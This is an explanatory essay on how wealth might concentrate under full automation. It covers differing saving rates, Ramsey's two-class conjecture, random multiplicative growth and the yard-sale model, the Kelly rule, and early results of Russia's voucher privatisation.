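A return of 30 per cent is high by today's standards, but Trammell and Patel think returns under full automation will probably be many times higher than 5 per cent. At 30 per cent, if Emma reinvests 90 per cent of her income and Frank reinvests 80 per cent, her wealth grows by 27 per cent a year and his by 24 per cent. After ten years she has 27 per cent more than he does, after a century about 11 times as much, and after two centuries about 119 times as much.

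Frank's fortune grows about two-billion-fold in the first century, so he is not poor. He also consumes more than Emma for the first 29 years, because he spends a fifth of his income and she spends a tenth.

A few savers are enough to concentrate ownership. If one person in a thousand saves like Emma and everyone else saves like Frank, the savers own half of everything after about 290 years and 99.9 per cent after about 580. Trammell and Patel point out that the reason some people save more doesn't matter, as long as they keep doing it. If people were thrifty in some decades and careless in others, many of the gaps in wealth would cancel out.

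A fixed cost of living can also widen gaps in wealth, even if everyone has the same habits. Suppose everyone needs $20,000 a year to live, spends exactly that, and earns 5 per cent a year on their wealth. Someone with $400,000 breaks even. Someone with $390,000 has to spend some of their capital each year and runs out after about 76 years, by which time someone who started with $410,000 has about $800,000. People who started with equal wealth would stay equal only until one of them had bad luck.

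### Whether equal returns would freeze the distribution

The writer Rudolf Laine expects the distribution of wealth to stay roughly as it is when machines take over the work, rather than become more unequal. As Scott Alexander summarises the argument on Astral Codex Ten, AI will give everyone about equally good investment advice, so everyone will earn the same return and all fortunes will grow at the same rate.

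Laine worried that today's unequal distribution would become permanent. The same argument would be reassuring if everyone started with equal shares, because those shares would then stay equal forever.

Trammell and Patel also expect people with the same budget for advice to get equally good advice eventually, but they disagree with Laine about saving. A fortune's growth depends on the return multiplied by the fraction reinvested, and Laine's conclusion follows only if everyone reinvests the same fraction. Even if Emma and Frank used the same adviser and owned the same assets, she would end up 11 times richer.

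If Frank prefers to enjoy his money early, a good AI adviser that serves his wishes will help him do that rather than tell him to save more.

Alexander gives an example that undermines the freeze. He imagines that just after superhuman AI arrives, investments grow about 1,000-fold a year and everyone receives a basic income of $50,000 a year. Someone who invests half of the first payment has $25 million a year later, while friends who spent theirs have only the next $50,000. Laine's picture is roughly right over a few years of ordinary returns, but it fails over a century unless people save at similar rates.

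### Where saving rates come from

Economists usually explain saving by patience. They give each person a discount factor β, which is how much a benefit a year from now is worth to them as a fraction of the same benefit today. If wellbeing is the logarithm of consumption and the person has no wage, the best plan is to consume a fraction 1 − β of everything they have each year, including that year's return, and keep the rest. With an annual return of r, their wealth therefore grows by a factor of β(1 + r) each year.

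At a 30 per cent return, Emma's saving implies a yearly discount factor (β) of about 0.977, and Frank's implies about 0.954. Emma therefore gives well-being a year from now 2.3 per cent less weight than well-being today, and Frank gives it 4.6 per cent less.

If the return were 5 per cent instead, Emma would reinvest about half of her income and Frank only 3 per cent. The ratio between their fortunes after a century would still be 11 to 1, because (1 + r) multiplies both fortunes and cancels out. A higher return therefore widens the gap faster only if people keep the same saving rates. If their patience stays the same, they adjust their saving and the ratio does not change, although a higher return still makes Frank much richer.

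Whether an impatient person gets richer or poorer depends on the return. Hayashi (2019), in *Investment in time preference and long-run distribution*, describes the usual result for a constant return: people whose discount rate is below it accumulate wealth without limit, and people whose discount rate is above it run down their wealth towards nothing. At a return of 30 per cent, only someone extremely impatient would run down their wealth, but at 4 per cent Frank would.

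### Ramsey's two classes

At the end of his 1928 paper on saving, the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey wrote that if some people were more patient than others, society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of the conjecture for an economy that still has wages. The reasoning is easiest to follow with three households whose discount rates are 3, 4 and 5 per cent:

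1. Capital is scarce at first and earns 6 per cent after depreciation, so all three households save.
2. As capital accumulates, its return falls. Once it is below 5 per cent, the least patient household begins to spend its savings.
3. Once the return is below 4 per cent, the middle household does the same.
4. The most patient household continues to save until the return reaches 3 per cent, and then holds its wealth steady. It owns all the capital, and the other two live on their wages.

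The households in Becker's model live forever, or are families that care about their descendants as much as themselves. Their discount rates never change, they foresee all future prices, they face no risk, and they cannot borrow. Truman Bewley showed in 1982 that if they could borrow, impatient households would borrow against their future wages to consume more early on, and after some finite time would consume nothing. This is a good reason to forbid people from borrowing against a basic income.

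Wages do not even out wealth here, as they do in Stiglitz's model, because Becker's impatient households choose not to save any of them.

Under full automation, impatient households no longer have a wage to fall back on, but they need not lose their capital, because the return no longer drops as capital accumulates. Frank's wealth grows forever, while his share of the total shrinks towards zero. How bad this is depends on whether people care about their absolute wealth or their share.

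### Exceptions

Some exceptions to Becker's result are technical and depend on households acting once a year rather than continuously. Economists have built examples of this kind in which capital moves in chaotic cycles, or in which impatient households never quite run out of wealth. Mitra and Sorger (2013) prove in *On Ramsey's conjecture* that these exceptions disappear when time is continuous, as it was in Ramsey's paper. The most patient household then owns everything after a finite time, whatever the starting point.

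Other exceptions arise when patience is not fixed. If people become more impatient as they consume more, a thrifty household that grows rich will eventually start to spend, and households of several types can keep some capital. If patience varies at random over time, no household remains the most patient for long enough to collect all the capital.

Patience might also rise with wealth, which would widen inequality. In Hayashi's model, households can spend money on becoming more patient, for example through education. Those that start with enough wealth and patience invest in both and keep gaining more of each. Those that start just below a threshold stop investing, become less patient, save less and grow poorer. This result depends on the model's assumptions, but the mechanism is plausible, and it would make small early gaps permanent.

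Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, study an economy in which new people keep arriving without any wealth. In the long run, either the most patient people own all the capital or others hold some too. Others can hold capital because a growing population needs a growing capital stock. The return on capital therefore has to stay high enough to keep the most patient saving, and it may then be high enough for others to save as well. The newcomers in this model can work, but under full automation they would need some other income before they could save.

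Hayashi also points out that if all households start with equal capital and equal earnings, the outcome passes the envy test of fairness, however unequal it becomes. Frank would not swap his whole consumption plan for Emma's, because hers gives him less in the years he cares about most. Hayashi gives two reasons why passing this test may not be enough. A plan that looked fair at the start may still produce results that people should not have to accept later. And if the "households" are really families spanning generations, Frank's descendants did not choose to be born into his, yet they inherit the results of his choices without having shared his early spending.

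### Do richer people save more?

Most evidence suggests that richer people save a larger share of their income. Karen Dynan, Jonathan Skinner and Stephen Zeldes found in *Do the Rich Save More?* (2004) that this holds for Americans with higher lifetime incomes. Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman found in *Wealth Inequality in the United States since 1913* (2016) that wealthier families save more, and that the bottom 90 per cent have saved close to nothing in recent decades.

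Piketty thinks the rich save a larger share of their income because they need to spend a smaller share on necessities. Trammell and Patel doubt that this is the main reason, because saving rates keep rising with income even among people who can easily afford necessities.

Using Norwegian tax records, Andreas Fagereng and colleagues reported in *Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution* (2019) that rich and middling households save about the same fraction of their income if capital gains are left out. When capital gains count as income, the rich save much more, because their shares and houses rise in value and they don't sell them, so part of their higher saving comes from keeping assets rather than from spending less.

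This makes the evidence harder to apply to an equal start. If everyone held the same assets and left them alone, saving rates might be much closer than they are today. But people with no wages and no experience of managing wealth would have to live on those assets. The data show that saving rates differ between people who differ in wealth, but are much weaker evidence of how far the rates would differ among people who started with equal wealth.

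### When everything has an owner

Growth at 27 per cent a year could not go on for long. Murphy calculates in *Limits to economic growth* that if energy use kept growing tenfold every century, roughly its recent pace, it would match the Sun's entire output in 1,300 years and the combined output of all the stars in the Milky Way 1,100 years later. Reaching the galaxy's output that soon is impossible, because even light needs about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. If energy use grew as fast as Emma's wealth, it would match the Sun's output in about 130 years.

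An economy could grow for a while without using more energy, by becoming more efficient or producing more services. Murphy argues that this growth must end too. If incomes kept rising while the supply of energy, food and materials stayed fixed, they would have to become almost free relative to income, and one person could then buy them all and raise the price.

Space settlement postpones the limit but cannot sustain compound growth. If settlers spread at a constant speed, the volume they reach after t years is proportional to t³, so it grows by a fraction of about 3 ÷ t each year. That is 0.3 per cent a year after 1,000 years and 0.0003 per cent a year after a million.

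Once people have claimed everything, reinvestment can no longer create more of it, and patience means using a fixed stock slowly. Economists call this the cake-eating problem. QuantEcon's *Optimal Savings I* derives the best plan, which is to consume the same fraction of the remaining cake each year:

1 − β^(1/γ).

Here γ measures how strongly a person dislikes uneven consumption. A more patient person, with a higher β, eats a smaller fraction.

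Suppose γ is 1, and Emma and Frank each own 2.5 galaxies' worth of fuel that keeps indefinitely. Emma discounts the future by one part in a million a year, and Frank by two parts in a million. After a million years, she has 37 per cent of her fuel left and he has 14 per cent. After 10 million years, she has about 22,000 times as much fuel as Frank.

But Emma has not gained at Frank's expense. Each will use 2.5 galaxies' worth of fuel in total, and Frank uses his sooner. A patient person gets more in total while capital is still growing, but with a fixed stock she gets the same amount later. So inequality in what remains is a poor measure of unfairness between Emma and Frank, though their descendants may see it differently.

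In Overcoming Bias' *Future Discounts*, the economist Robin Hanson expects people to identify and claim most useful resources within a few million years. People who discount the future heavily will dominate at first, but those who discount it lightly will eventually take over, even if they start as a tiny minority. With discount rates like Emma's and Frank's, if one person in a million were patient, that group would own half of the remaining fuel after about 14 million years.

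Hanson adds that this depends on secure property and resources that don't decay. If owners face a 1 per cent chance of theft every million years, they can expect to keep almost none of their fuel for a billion years, so they might as well use most of it sooner. The effect would be the same if guarding the fuel used up 1 per cent of it every million years, or if the government taxed it at that rate and spent the proceeds. These losses would matter little to Frank, who would have burned nearly everything within a few million years anyway, but a great deal to someone who hoped to own the last fuel in the galaxy.

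If people can sell their stocks, the patient may acquire them much earlier. *Economic Growth and Property Rights on Natural Resources* (Borissov and Pakhnin, 2016) models an economy that runs on labour, capital and an exhaustible resource such as oil. Under private ownership, only the most patient people draw income from capital and the resource in the long run, and their patience determines the speed of extraction. Under public ownership, everyone gets an equal share of the resource income and votes on the speed of extraction, so the median person's patience determines it.

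If the most patient people discount the future by 1 per cent a year and the median voter by 3 per cent, private owners use up about 1 per cent of the remaining stock each year and voters about 3 per cent. After a century, the private owners have 37 per cent left and the public has 5 per cent. Common ownership of the stars might keep incomes more equal but exhaust the stars sooner. Borissov and Pakhnin warn that the comparison can reverse if extreme inequality makes people less patient or a society less stable.

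### How long family fortunes last

The most familiar limit on fortunes is the division of estates among children. Alexander notes that if a tycoon has four children and each of them has four, every grandchild gets a sixteenth of the fortune. He thinks this limit is weaker when returns are high, because each share grows back quickly.

That is true of a fortune's absolute size but not of its size relative to others, because everyone's wealth grows at the same high return. Relative wealth depends on how family size compares with saving. Emma's wealth roughly doubles relative to Frank's every 30 years. If after 30 years she leaves her estate to four children and he leaves his to two, all six inherit nearly the same amount. Cheap reproductive technology might let a rich person have thousands of children, but Alexander doubts that it would solve the problem, since other rich people would keep their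 fortunes undivided.

Large fortunes have historically faded, but slowly. In *Intergenerational Wealth Mobility in England, 1858–2012* (2015), Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins used rare surnames to trace wealth at death and found that about 70 to 75 per cent of a family's advantage, measured on a logarithmic scale, passed to the next generation. At 70 per cent, if a family had 100 times the typical wealth, its children would be expected to have 25 times the typical wealth, and its descendants five generations on about twice. Guglielmo Barone and Sauro Mocetti found that people in Florence whose surnames were prosperous in 1427 still tended to be somewhat richer in 2011.

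On the same scale, Laine's frozen distribution would mean that families passed on 100 per cent of an advantage, and the figure would be above 100 if richer families saved more. Nobody has observed a large economy in that condition. The English and Florentine families lived in economies where outsiders could earn wages and found companies, and full automation would close both routes. Children would also gain much less from their parents' knowledge and connections. According to Trammell and Patel, children's wealth would depend only on how much their parents had per child and what fraction the parents passed on.

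One remaining limit would be that heirs sometimes squander everything. Without wages, the loss would be permanent, so Trammell and Patel expect families to try harder to prevent it.

### Owners who never spend

A trust can pass wealth to descendants without letting them spend it quickly, and a foundation can preserve wealth for a cause in the same way. American law generally requires foundations to spend 5 per cent of their assets a year. A foundation that earns 5 per cent a year therefore stays about the same size, but one that earns 30 per cent still grows quickly.

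The table gives each owner the same starting wealth and a 30 per cent return.

| Owner | Yearly growth | Wealth after a century, compared with Frank's |
|---|---|---|
| A trust that spends nothing | 30% | 113 times |
| Emma, who reinvests 90% | 27% | 11 times |
| A foundation that spends 5% of its assets | 25% | 2.2 times |
| Frank, who reinvests 80% | 24% | The same |

If such trusts began with 1 per cent of all wealth and everyone else saved like Frank, the trusts would own half of it after 97 years. This could happen without any living person being especially patient, as long as one generation wrote the rules and later ones could not change them.

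Some philanthropists already support the idea. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* gives the example of $1,000 growing at 5 per cent a year to $17 million after 200 years. The fund's share of world wealth would rise only if other owners reinvested less than it did.

Very few funds have managed anything like this. *Should patient philanthropists invest differently* lists the obvious dangers: an economic collapse could make the money worthless, someone could tax, seize or steal it, and later trustees might spend it on something the founder never wanted. AI could reduce the last danger, because an AI trustee may be easier to bind to a policy than a human one. It would not stop a hostile legislature, and a fund that owned half of everything would be an inviting target.

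### Early investors and everyone born later

If people lived very long lives, their estates would not even come up for division. They would probably also pass on less wealth. Trammell and Patel cite research suggesting that around half of what people leave to their heirs is money they had meant to spend themselves but died too soon to use. People who expected to live for thousands of years would have little reason to give that money to their heirs.

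Today the young can catch up by saving part of their wages. Full automation would leave them without wages to save, so Alexander suggests that the largest gap might open between generations. By the time a newcomer received their first basic income payment, people alive today could have been investing for a thousand years.

Suppose everyone gets $50,000 a year, invests half of it at 5 per cent and reinvests the returns. Someone who has done this for 100 years has about $65 million, and someone who has done it for 20 years has about $830,000. The younger person will reach $65 million in another 80 years, but the older one's wealth will also have grown over that time. However long they both continue, the older one will have at least about 50 times as much.

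The gap is that large because the payment stays fixed while capital grows. If the basic income also rose by 5 per cent a year, each past year's saving would be worth as much today as this year's, so wealth would be proportional to the number of years a person had been saving. The older person would then be five times as rich, rather than 79 times. After another thousand years, they would be only about 8 per cent richer.

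## Luck and unequal returns

People who save the same fraction of their income can still become unequal in wealth, because some investments turn out better than others. This can happen even if everyone is equally skilled at investing.

### What a fair coin does to equal fortunes

Suppose everyone starts with 1 unit of wealth and tosses a coin once a round. Heads raises their wealth by 20 per cent and tails cuts it by 20 per cent. In a large population the gains and losses balance, so the average stays at 1. But one head and one tail, in either order, multiply a person's wealth by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. After 100 rounds, someone with the typical 50 heads and 50 tails has 0.96⁵⁰, or about 0.13.

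A person needs at least 56 heads to finish with more than they started with, and only about 14 per cent of people toss that many. The luckiest 1 per cent own nearly 40 per cent of all the wealth.

This process is called random multiplicative growth, because each round multiplies a person's wealth by a random factor. Greenberg and Gao (2023), in *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling*, trace its use in economics to Robert Gibrat and D. G. Champernowne. After many rounds the logarithm of wealth follows a bell curve, and the Gini coefficient is about

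2Φ(σ√(t ÷ 2)) − 1.

Here t is the number of rounds, σ is the standard deviation of one round's change in the logarithm of wealth (0.20 for this coin), and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. The coefficient is 0.85 after 100 rounds and keeps rising towards 1. Extra growth of 30 per cent a round for everyone would not change the coefficient, but wages would hold it down, as in Stiglitz's model.

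### Fair bets that end with one owner

In the coin example people never deal with each other. Chakraborti, in *Distributions of money in model markets of economy* (2002), had them bet in pairs, in what became known as the yard-sale model. The usual version works like this:

1. Give everyone the same wealth.
2. Pick two people at random.
3. Set a stake equal to a fixed fraction of the poorer person's wealth, say 20 per cent.
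4. Toss a fair coin and move the stake from the loser to the winner.
5. Return to step 2.

The stake represents a pricing mistake, in which one side pays slightly too much or too little. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) explains why the size of the stake depends on the poorer person's wealth. If each person staked a fraction of their own wealth, the richer person would expect to lose more than they gained and would refuse to trade.

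Chakraborti simulated 1,000 traders who made fair bets with each other, staking random amounts up to the poorer trader's whole wealth. After 15 million trades, or 30,000 per trader, more than 99 per cent of them had nothing. In this model, one trader eventually ends up with all the wealth.

*A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model* (Börgers and Greengard, 2023) gives a short proof that this always happens. It measures concentration as the sum of the squares of each person's wealth. If two people have 60 and 40 units, the sum is 5,200. Suppose the two people trade with a stake of 8 units. If the richer one wins, their wealth becomes 68 and 32, and the sum rises to 5,648. If the poorer one wins, their wealth becomes 52 and 48, and the sum falls to 5,008. The average of the two sums is 5,328, which is 128 more than before, or twice the square of the stake.

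Each bet therefore raises the expected sum by twice the square of its stake. But the sum cannot exceed the square of the players' combined wealth, so the stakes must shrink towards zero. A stake is a fraction of the poorer player's wealth, so this can happen only if all but one of the players run out of money.

A player's chance of becoming the final owner equals their share of wealth at the start, so each of 1,000 players who start with equal wealth has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Börgers and Greengard add that playing more cautiously by staking less doesn't change this chance.

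Tilting the coin towards the poorer player helps only if the tilt is large enough. With stakes of 20 per cent, the poorer player has to win more than 55 per cent of the time. Below that threshold, wealth can still concentrate completely even when the poorer player gains on average from every bet, as Bustos-Guajardo and Moukarzel point out in *Yard-Sale exchange on networks* (2012).

A small tax works better. If a government takes a fraction χ of everyone's wealth each round and shares the proceeds equally, everyone always has at least χ times the average. Any rate above zero therefore stops one person from owning everything, but a 1 per cent tax guarantees each person only a hundredth of the average.

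Whether growth helps depends on who gets it. *Simulation of a generalized asset exchange model with economic growth* (Liu, Lubbers and colleagues, 2021) models a growing yard-sale economy of 2,500 people. When poorer people received a larger share of the growth than they held of the wealth, inequality stabilized, everyone got richer, and people kept changing places in the wealth ranking. When growth was proportional to wealth, one person ended up with almost everything, as in an economy without growth. Under full automation, if all capital earned the same return, growth would be proportional to wealth unless people also received something like a basic income.

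### How well the model fits

*The Affine Wealth Model* (Li, Boghosian and Li, 2016) compares an extended yard-sale model with ten surveys of American household wealth from 1989 to 2016, plus the Forbes list of the 400 richest people. The extended model includes redistribution at rate χ, allows debt, and tilts the coin towards the richer player by an amount that rises with a parameter ζ. The tilt represents advantages such as cheaper loans. If ζ is larger than χ, a vanishingly small group ends up with a fixed share of all wealth, equal to 1 − χ/ζ when nobody is in debt.

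The model's curve of cumulative wealth differs from the real one by about 0.15 per cent on average. For 2016, the best fit has a χ of 0.036 and a ζ of 0.050, and the tiny group at the top holds about 30 per cent of American wealth. Bruce Boghosian, a mathematician at Tufts University, reports in Scientific American's *Is Inequality Inevitable?* (2019) that the errors for European countries are typically below half a per cent.

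But Li and colleagues chose three numbers to make a smooth curve fit. They did not measure χ from tax records or ζ from actual trades. They also assumed that wealth was always close to its long-run distribution, although the Gini coefficient in their data rose from 0.79 to 0.86 over the period. (Trammell and Patel's figure of 0.75 comes from a different source.)

Boghosian concludes that luck matters much more than people usually think, and that the virtue they attribute to the wealthy is "completely unjustified". The yard-sale model's fit does not establish this, because differences in thrift could produce a similar curve. Greenberg and Gao note that a modeller who is free to choose how a trait like thrift varies can obtain nearly any distribution. They think nobody has yet identified the process that generates inequality in real market economies. Although the yard-sale model is good evidence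 that luck could be enough to produce inequality, it is weak evidence that luck is the actual cause.

### When trade spreads wealth instead

Bouchaud and Mézard, in *Wealth condensation in a simple model of economy* (2000), reached nearly the opposite conclusion about trade. In their model, people have random investment returns, and they also buy things from each other. Everyone spends a fraction J of their wealth each year. In the simplest case, everyone receives an equal share of what the others spend, so trade changes a person's wealth W each year by

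J × (average wealth − W).

People with less than the average therefore gain from trade and people with more lose. Luck pulls fortunes apart while spending pulls them together, and the distribution settles down. Among the rich, the number of people with more than W is proportional to 1 ÷ W^μ, where

μ = 1 + J ÷ σ²

and 2σ² is the yearly variance of investment returns. With Bouchaud and Mézard's rough figures, a J of 1 per cent and a σ of 10 per cent, μ is 2, so a fortune ten times as large is a hundred times as rare. The Gini coefficient is then 0.50. Doubling J lowers it to about 0.38, and halving J raises it to about 0.64.

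Inequality is worse when people have few trading partners. When people had only four partners on average, and J was less than about 0.3 times σ², a handful of people held a large part of the wealth, regardless of population size. Bouchaud and Mézard conclude that encouraging trade, particularly with distant partners, reduces inequality.

The model's formula for trade is also the formula for a flat wealth tax at rate J with the proceeds shared equally, which explains why trade equalises wealth in the model. Treating trade this way is reasonable when someone buys a meal from a cook, because the buyer eats the meal and the cook keeps the money, but it is wrong when someone buys a house or a galaxy at the correct price, because neither side's wealth changes.

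Spending reaches poor people only if they have something to sell, which today is mostly their labour. Under full automation, the money spent on a restaurant meal would go to the owners of the robot that cooked it. If each person's sales were proportional to their capital, people would get back about as much as they spent, and spending would no longer reduce inequality.

Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell's *Growing Artificial Societies* (1996) describes a simulation called Sugarscape, in which inequality appears without any bets. Simulated people move around a grid on which sugar grows. Each moves to the richest free square in sight, collects the sugar and burns some of it to stay alive. In one run, the Gini coefficient for stored sugar rose from about 0.23 to about 0.50. Luck played a part, since some people started near plenty of sugar. But the people also differed in how far they could see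 and how fast they burned sugar, so Sugarscape is poor evidence about what luck does to people of equal ability.

### Sharing the risk

The main objection to the yard-sale model is that people normally trade because both sides gain. In *Worrying trends in econophysics* (2006), Gallegati, Keen and colleagues complain that such models treat wealth like energy in a gas, which collisions transfer but never create, whereas real economies produce new wealth.

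The original model can fairly be criticised for leaving out production, but adding production does not by itself stop wealth from concentrating. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, the economy grew, but one person still ended up with nearly everything if the growth was shared in proportion to wealth. The size of people's mistakes about price matters more, and these may be small. The rate of concentration rises with the square of the typical mistake, so if AI advisers reduced that mistake from 20 per cent of the poorer person's wealth to 2 per cent, wealth would take about a hundred times as many trades to concentrate.

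People can also protect themselves by pooling their risks. Suppose the coin-tossers form groups, and the members of each group divide their combined wealth equally after each round.

| People in each group | Typical holding after 100 rounds | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| Everyone | 1 | 0 |

An index fund, which holds a slice of every company on the market, lets people share investment gains and losses without having to arrange it among themselves. If everyone put all their money into the same fund, their wealth would rise and fall by the same percentage, so a crash that halved everyone's wealth would leave the ratios unchanged. Even if only one person held the fund, that person's share of total wealth would stay constant while other people's shares varied with their luck, as long as the person reinvested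 like everyone else and the fund covered all assets.

So luck creates lasting inequality only where people can't or won't share the risk. A founder may have to keep a large stake in one company to persuade others to invest, and some people enjoy gambling. In space, distance can also prevent sharing, because the owner of a galaxy beyond the halfway point could never send an insurance payment to Earth. Settlers there could share risks only with their neighbours.

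Under the yard-sale rules, wealth would end up with many local owners instead of one if people traded only with their neighbours. *Extended Yard Sale model of wealth distribution on Erdős-Rényi random networks* (2025) cites a proof by Börgers and Greengard that no two neighbours can both stay rich under this restriction.

### How far AI advisers would make returns equal

If everyone had the same AI adviser, nobody could beat the market through greater skill. The forum post *If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate* argues that luck would still decide who owned most. Early on, AI agents would have thousands of promising ideas and could not predict which would pay best. The agents that happened to choose well would grow fastest and buy up or outcompete the others. Because they could copy themselves to manage new businesses, they would not become less efficient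 as they grew. Eventually, one enormous company might remain, with its shares divided very unequally.

The post offers no data, and its argument depends on people not diversifying their investments at the beginning. People who diversified would miss the fastest returns, as the post says, but they would also avoid the slowest and keep their share of the total. Once everyone holds shares in the same company, as they do at the end of the post, luck at least stops widening the gaps, because everyone earns the same return.

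Equally good advisers will also give different advice if they serve their clients' wishes. They will recommend a risky portfolio to someone who wants a chance of a thousand galaxies and a safe one to someone who wants to be sure of keeping two.

Advice also costs money. If a study costs $10,000 a year and raises an investor's annual return by 1 percentage point, it pays for itself only if they have more than $1 million invested. If AI can do the same study for $10, it is worth buying for anyone with more than $1,000 invested. Trammell and Patel still expect large fortunes to have some advantage, because the amount of advice needed to earn a given return may not grow in proportion to the money invested. Someone with a thousand times as much money can then buy much deeper research with a smaller fraction of their wealth. Small investors could match this by sharing an adviser.

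Trammell and Patel acknowledge that some firms, such as an automated version of the trading firm Jane Street, might begin with valuable private knowledge. They expect this advantage to fade as the world changes and that knowledge becomes less relevant.

### Larger fortunes earn more

Returns today are far from equal. Andreas Fagereng, Luigi Guiso, Davide Malacrino and Luigi Pistaferri studied twelve years of Norwegian tax records in *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (2020). They found that people's average returns on net worth had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. A person at the 90th percentile of wealth earned 18 percentage points more a year than a person at the 10th.

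Much of that 18-point gap probably reflects debt, since interest on a loan can wipe out the return of someone who owns little more than they owe. An earlier version of the paper found a gap of only 3 points when people were ranked by their financial wealth. But even a small gap matters if it lasts. If two equal fortunes earn 8 and 5 per cent a year and all the returns are reinvested, the first will be about 17 times as large as the second after a century.

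Some people also earned higher returns than others year after year, even within narrow classes of assets. The authors attribute this partly to risk and the size of the holding, and partly to financial knowledge and business talent. AI could supply the knowledge and talent, but it would not by itself remove the advantages of a larger holding.

American university endowments show those advantages more directly, since they are all professionally managed. According to Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, Harvard, Yale and Princeton earned 10.2 per cent a year after inflation between 1980 and 2010, while endowments under $100 million earned 6.2 per cent. If two funds started at the same size, the one earning the higher rate would be three times as large after thirty years. Piketty argues that large funds earn more because they can hire better managers and have a wider choice of investments.

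Even if everyone starts with the same amount, luck soon makes some fortunes larger. If larger fortunes then earn higher rates of return, leads that would otherwise be temporary become permanent.

### Companies closed to small investors

Young private companies may be the most important investments that small savers cannot buy. A good part of each year's economic growth comes from small firms that expand very quickly, largely by taking business from older ones. While these small firms are private, most of the gain goes to founders, early employees and large investors. Small savers who wait for Anthropic's planned listing will be buying into a company already valued at more than $1 trillion.

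Trammell and Patel calculate that private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now. They attribute the rise mainly to the growing importance of ideas and technology compared with equipment. An outsider can count a company's machines but can't easily judge its secret research, and publishing the research would reduce its value to the company. Large investors can afford to investigate, so they will pay more for a stake in the company than the public would.

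Suppose that private capital starts at 19 per cent of all corporate wealth and grows by 10 per cent a year, while public companies grow by 7 per cent. After 50 years, private capital would be 48 per cent of the total. People who held only a public index fund would have 29 times as much as before, but their share of all corporate wealth would have fallen by more than a third.

The barrier to investing in private companies is only partial. Public companies own parts of private ones, as Microsoft does of OpenAI, and banks lend small savers' deposits to private firms, though savers earn little on them. AI might also lower the barrier by making secret technology easier to value or small savings easier to combine. But companies list their shares partly to reach a larger pool of money, so if a few people owned nearly everything, few companies would list just to reach everyone else's small savings.

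New companies have also helped to break up old fortunes, because founders without inherited wealth could overtake the heirs of earlier founders. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop when AI systems start the companies, because an AI entrepreneur would itself be capital, and its profits would go to whoever already owned it.

### The Kelly rule

Even if everyone could buy the same investments, some people would put more at risk than others. The Kelly rule tells an investor to risk the fraction of their wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which in the long run gives the fastest typical growth. For a bet with even odds that gains b or loses a for each dollar at risk, that fraction is

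(b − a) ÷ 2ab.

Boghosian's article in Scientific American describes a coin toss that adds 20 per cent to the amount bet or takes away 17 per cent. The average gain is 1.5 per cent a toss, but a player who bets everything on every toss has 1.2 × 0.83 = 0.996 of their starting money after one win and one loss. The typical player who bets this way therefore slowly loses nearly all their money. The Kelly rule recommends betting about 44 per cent of one's wealth on each toss.

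| Fraction at risk | Typical wealth after 1,000 tosses, starting from 1 | Average wealth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 22% (half the Kelly amount) | 12 | 27 |
| 44% (the Kelly amount) | 27 | 730 |
| 88% (twice the Kelly amount) | 1 | 510,000 |
| Everything | 0.13 | 2.9 million |

The averages in the lower rows come from a very few extraordinarily lucky people. After 10,000 tosses, a Kelly investor typically has about 3,700 times the wealth of someone who risked half as much on the same tosses.

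Trammell and Patel conclude from this that the share of wealth owned by people who invest roughly as the Kelly rule recommends will almost certainly approach 100% over time, even if everyone starts with the same wealth, saves at the same rate and can buy the same investments. If the rich also have access to better investments, the eventual owners will come only from those who were richest at the beginning.

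Kelly investors may need a very long time to come out ahead, however. If 8 billion people each tossed a separate coin and half of them risked everything, the lucky few in that half could together own more than all the Kelly investors for thousands of rounds. Trammell and Patel therefore advise people who are far behind and want a large share to take unusually big risks, and warn that they will probably go bust.

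The Kelly rule suits someone who values wealth according to its logarithm. Someone who instead thinks that a thousand galaxies would be a thousand times as good as one, because they would support a thousand times as much life, should bet everything on every toss, even though they will almost certainly end up with next to nothing.

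## What happened when equal or random shares were handed out

Governments have handed out equal claims on companies and land, given away farms by lottery, and wiped out large fortunes through war and revolution. People could still earn wages in all of these cases, so none of them fully tests what would happen under full automation. But they do show what made holdings unequal in practice, including fraud and force, which the mathematical models leave out.

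| Case | Could people sell? | What made holdings unequal | Would that remain if labour had no value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian vouchers, 1992–94 | Yes | Cheap sales, privileges for insiders, self-dealing | Yes |
| Czech vouchers, 1992–94 | Only after exchanging them for shares | Fund managers who looted companies | Yes |
| Native American allotments, from 1887 | After a waiting period | Government seizure, taxes, fraud, sales | Yes |
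| Farms in South Korea and Taiwan, from about 1950 | Under tight limits | Farmland stayed fairly equal; industry did not, partly through connections | Connections would |
| Alaska Native corporations, from 1971 | No | Luck, date of birth | Yes |
| Georgia's land lottery, 1832 | Yes | Probably differences in skill and self-control | Self-control would |
| Chinese elites after 1949 | Wealth confiscated | Education, attitudes, family ties | All but the earnings from education |
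| Slaveholders after 1865 | Slaves freed | Marriage and connections | Yes |

### Vouchers for Russian industry

After the Soviet Union broke up, the Russian state owned nearly all the country's factories. In October 1992 it began giving each citizen, children included, a voucher to exchange for company shares, put into an investment fund or sell. Collecting a voucher cost 25 roubles, about 5 US cents. Its face value was 10,000 roubles, then about $32 according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). By the end of January 1993, people had collected almost 97 per cent of the vouchers.

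Everyone got the same voucher, but the vouchers did not divide Russian industry equally. *Privatizing Russia* (Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, 1993) explains that the reformers had to win over managers and workers, who could otherwise have blocked the plan. In 78 per cent of companies, the staff chose an option that let them buy 51 per cent of the shares at 1.7 times book value, a very low price after months of rapid inflation. The average company then sold only about a fifth of its shares for vouchers. A worker at a valuable company could get cheap shares as well as a voucher, while a teacher or a pensioner got only the voucher.

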